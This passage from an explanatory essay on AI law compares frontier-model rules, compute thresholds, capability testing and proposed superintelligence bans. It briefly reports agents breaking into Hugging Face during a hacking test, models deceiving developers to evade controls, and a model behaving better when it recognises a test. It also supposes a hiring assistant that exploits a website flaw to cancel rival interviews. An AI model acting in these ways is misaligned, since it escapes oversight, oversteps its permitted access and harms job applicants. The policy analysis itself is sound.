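Rules on uses have another gap, because they apply only once somebody uses a system for something the law covers, such as sorting job applications. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If a more capable system escaped control in the same way, a law about hiring or lending wouldn't apply.

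Some governments have therefore added rules that apply to models based on how capable they are or how much computing went into training them, regardless of their use.

### What the rules require

The table compares three laws and a voluntary agreement. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
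| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
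| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

The EU's law is the strictest of these. The law defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's unusually strong capabilities and could do widespread damage to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The law's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company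 to withdraw the model from the European market. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

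This threshold is far below extinction, since one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. But it applies only to a "single incident", so it excludes Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller harms add up, and the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only where this reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued past the 15-day reporting deadline about whether the break-in met that test. California's law does have an advantage in cases like this, because it requires large developers to assess the risks from models they use only internally. The EU's duties mostly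 apply to models that a company puts on the market.

The American penalties are also small. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, while the EU could fine it $600 million. New York's bill, as first passed, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without the ban that was closer to California's. Illinois has taken up a similar approach in SB 315.

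### Washington's voluntary accord

Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company is meant to monitor what its models can do during training and use, and to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are then supposed to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.

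Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither names a common auditor nor sets a testing method, so the companies have to choose their own auditors. One company could therefore satisfy the accord with a much easier audit than its rival's. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which may narrow the difference.

The accord could still have some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that a company that breaks a public promise may face claims for deceptive practices, and that securities regulators may act if the promise misled investors. Courts may also come to treat the four layers as part of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. The accord's text also states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps".

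Congress may act first. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, but Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the House from January.

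The states' freedom to go further matters because the White House has opposed even modest state laws from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports, much as California does. The White House called his bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia also opposed a separate federal proposal to freeze state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a December panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules burden small firms most.

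### Computing power as a measure of danger

Lawmakers favor counting operations because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. For a language model, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text it trains on. For each piece of text, each parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction and four more to calculate how changing the parameters would affect the error. A model with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion pieces of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

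Large training runs are also hard to hide. The chips that companies were buying in 2024 could realistically perform 400 trillion useful operations a second each, and at that rate 100,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations.

But the number of training operations is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. Training it on 14.8 trillion pieces took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding.

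Methods also keep improving. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while covering more and more large models that are ordinary for their time.

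A company can also use more computing power after training, getting better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies. Neither changes the number of operations that went into training. Small specialised models can be dangerous too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

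Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds of this kind were likely to fail because the relationship between computing power and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them the same year as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Their more modest claim holds up well. A ban on training models with 10²⁶ operations would be hard to justify on safety grounds alone, but requiring a company to run some tests at that threshold is a small burden if the model proves harmless.

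California's revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a company with no revenue could train an enormous model and still escape the duties for large developers. The company Safe Superintelligence said when it started in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Capability tests measure the danger more directly than the number of operations used in training. Regulators could apply a rule to any model that can help a novice make a known virus, or can break into well-defended computers on its own, however many operations it took to train.

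The main difficulty is that it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Testers may use poor instructions or the wrong tools, and a customer may find better ones after release. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiment.

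Developers now mostly design these tests and judge the results themselves. They have a reason to be lenient, because finding a model dangerous leads to expensive security measures and lost sales. Outside testers have less of this incentive, but they usually get less time and less access to the model.

Testing can also come too late. A model has to exist before anyone can test it, and the July break-in happened during OpenAI's own hacking test. A sensible rule would therefore use the expected amount of computing to decide which projects need secure facilities and monitoring before training begins, then add restrictions if tests find something worrying. The proposed audits of AI systems that help build their successors would instead be triggered by how a company uses a model internally. That trigger is closer to I. J. Good's worry than computing or test scores are, but regulators would have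 to decide how little human involvement is too little.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some people think testing and reporting are not enough for a machine that might be impossible to stop. They want to ban superintelligence and keep other AI legal, which would require a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply.

The federal government's current use of the term does not help draw the line. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, as Arnold & Porter explain, so it presumably covers programs that recommend films. Trump's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition, but only Congress can put one into a statute.

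In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar offered a more serious definition of superintelligence. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. This might already cover some chatbots, which do as well as most people at translating, coding and passing exams. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill later that month, their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

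The second version is narrower but still leaves open which people a model is compared with and which domains count. A model might beat the average adult in most domains years before it beat the best specialists. If the list had twenty domains, a model that exceeded people in eleven would be illegal, and its maker might make it legal by weakening it in a domain that has little to do with risk, such as crosswords or poetry.

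Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. This criterion describes the actual danger much better, but only a disaster would prove conclusively that a system met it. Regulators would have to infer the ability from simpler ones, such as hacking, deception and running for long periods without help, and specialists would disagree about how much of each was enough.

Much of the bill's effect would come from its other provisions. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to bypass a shutdown command. Individuals who broke the prohibition could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Because the penalties are so severe, researchers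 need to know in advance which experiments are crimes.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that defines superintelligence but relies on testing. According to CongressDocket, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines superintelligence as long-term autonomous operation combined with superhuman cognitive performance. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day, a figure given in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). A year's violation would cost at least $365 million, a far heavier penalty than California's.

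Drafters can avoid having to define superintelligence by limiting computing instead. A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones. But training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times that much computing, so the treaty would stop companies from training new models of a kind that millions of people already use. Aguirre's proposal to keep AI a tool would restrict systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. That would leave more AI lawful, but regulators would again have to judge what a system can do.

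A prohibition needn't be permanent. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes an appeal by Hinton, Bengio and others to keep a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, and strong public support. This gives researchers a goal. But the specialists who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of millions, so a ban that waited for consensus might last a very long time.

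### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that limit who may build powerful AI. They compare these policies to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but think limits on AI would work much less well because knowledge spreads easily and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. A government would need increasingly intrusive powers over computing and research to enforce the limits for long.

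They also think restriction makes society more fragile. If three companies supplied all advanced AI, one hidden flaw could affect a third of the world's hospitals and banks at once. So few suppliers would also have a lot of political power. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, worries more about the authoritarians who control the software than about superintelligence, which she doesn't think is coming.

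Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Governments would fund defences, collect information about failures, train their own experts and keep many developers in business. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded without banning it, by introducing new rules that halt trading when prices move too fast.

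That example works because the market survived the first crash. Those who want to act before there is proof argue that if a capable system escaped control, regulators might not get a chance to write the next rule, and that decisive evidence could arrive too late for new laws and treaties to help. According to Common Dreams, Hinton recently said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. In November the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian called for companies to immediately stop training new frontier models and for the United States to negotiate a similar deal with China.

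Competition with China is also the usual objection to a pause, because a country that stops alone may give its rival the lead. This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one against an international agreement, particularly one that limits large training runs, since governments might be able to detect data centres with 100,000 chips. Verification would get harder as developers needed fewer chips to train equally capable models.

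If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence, relying on resilience could mean missing humanity's only chance to prevent a disaster. An unnecessary ban would deprive the world of medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, and leave a few governments and companies with powers over computing that they may never give up. Reporting and testing rules would do much less harm than a ban if the danger turned out to be small, but they could create false confidence if it turned out to be large.

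Estimates of the harm a pause would do depend heavily on their assumptions. Suppose a five-year pause delayed medicines that would have saved ten million lives. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. But if superintelligence would cure nearly every disease, a five-year delay might lead to 300 million deaths, since about 60 million people die each year. The pause would then have to cut the risk by almost 4 percentage points. Nobody knows how much a pause would cut the risk, and it could even raise it by sending the best researchers to a less careful country.

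Industry estimates of the cost of regulation need the same caution. Schruers's trade group estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.

### Measures that both sides can accept

People who disagree about superintelligence can still agree that companies should report serious incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor need the reports to find out whether failures come gradually, and people who fear a takeover need them as early warnings. A useful system would include near misses and failed escape attempts, which California's definition mostly leaves out. Companies will probably report as little as they can unless the system also protects them from some of the embarrassment, as aviation does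 for pilots who report their own mistakes.

Outside audits have similarly wide appeal, and the six companies in the accord have already promised them. Their usefulness will depend on details such as who chooses the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An AI auditor would be more independent if a regulator assigned it, or if the company couldn't dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

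Liability also fits both views, as long as nobody relies on it for disasters that no company could pay for. Lawmakers could require companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect safety measures. But insurers have no past cases to help them price the risk of an AI takeover, so they would either guess at a price or exclude takeovers from coverage.

Stronger defences may be the easiest measure to agree on, because they would be useful even if AI stopped improving. Software companies can fix security flaws before criminals find them. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences, whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would also help against natural epidemics. None of this would reliably stop a superintelligence, but it would make the earlier steps in most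 AI takeover scenarios harder.

There are signs of political agreement on some of these measures. In November, Democrats and Republicans in the House formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues reported that the business group Leadership Now proposed mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. That authority will be harder to agree on, because officials could also use it to block harmless models.

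### A hiring assistant built on a frontier model

A single product can fall under both kinds of rule. Suppose a hotel group with staff in Dublin and Denver buys an AI assistant that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails the best ones to arrange interviews. A software vendor built the assistant on a frontier model, which it rents from the model's developer.

| Company | Rules on uses | Rules on models |
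|---|---|---|
| Hotel group | Discrimination law; duties in Colorado from January 2027 to notify applicants and offer human review; EU duties from December 2027 to inform workers and supervise the system | None |
| Vendor | Possible liability as the employer's agent, as in *Mobley*; EU duties from December 2027 on training data, records and human oversight | Normally none |
| Model's developer | Few, unless it sells a hiring product itself | Safety tests, a published safety plan, incident reports and security; in the EU, technical information for vendors |

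The vendor might train the model further on old hiring decisions. Under the Commission's guidelines, the vendor would normally become the developer of a new model only if this extra training took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that would be over 3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than the vendor is likely to use.

If the assistant marks people down for career gaps, the developer's safety tests probably won't reveal it, because those tests cover dangers such as help with weapons and hacking. The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but hiring bias isn't one of the four risks listed in the code of practice. Applicants would have to rely on the duties of the hotel group and the vendor. Those duties would be the same if the vendor switched to a small model below every computing threshold.

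The hiring rules, in turn, do not reduce the risks that the frontier model poses outside hiring. Even if the hotel group treated every applicant fairly, another customer might still use the same model to plan a cyberattack, or the next version might escape from a test before any hotel had bought it.

Other harms could fall under neither set of rules. Suppose the assistant, told to fill jobs quickly, exploits a flaw in a recruitment website and cancels candidates' interviews with other hotels. It hasn't discriminated against anyone, and the damage is far below $1 billion. Laws on computer misuse or data protection might apply, but the three companies would probably blame each other. A duty to report such incidents would at least let the developer find out whether assistants at other companies were doing the same.

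The most easily overlooked harm comes from many employers using the same model. Suppose a woman applies to ten hotels, each of which rejects half its applicants. If the hotels judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If they all rank applicants with the same model and settings, it could be as high as one in two. Each hotel might pass a bias audit, because the model needn't disadvantage any legally protected group, and the developer might comply with every safety law. None of the duties in the table requires anyone to compare results across employers, which is the only way to discover that the same people are being rejected everywhere.
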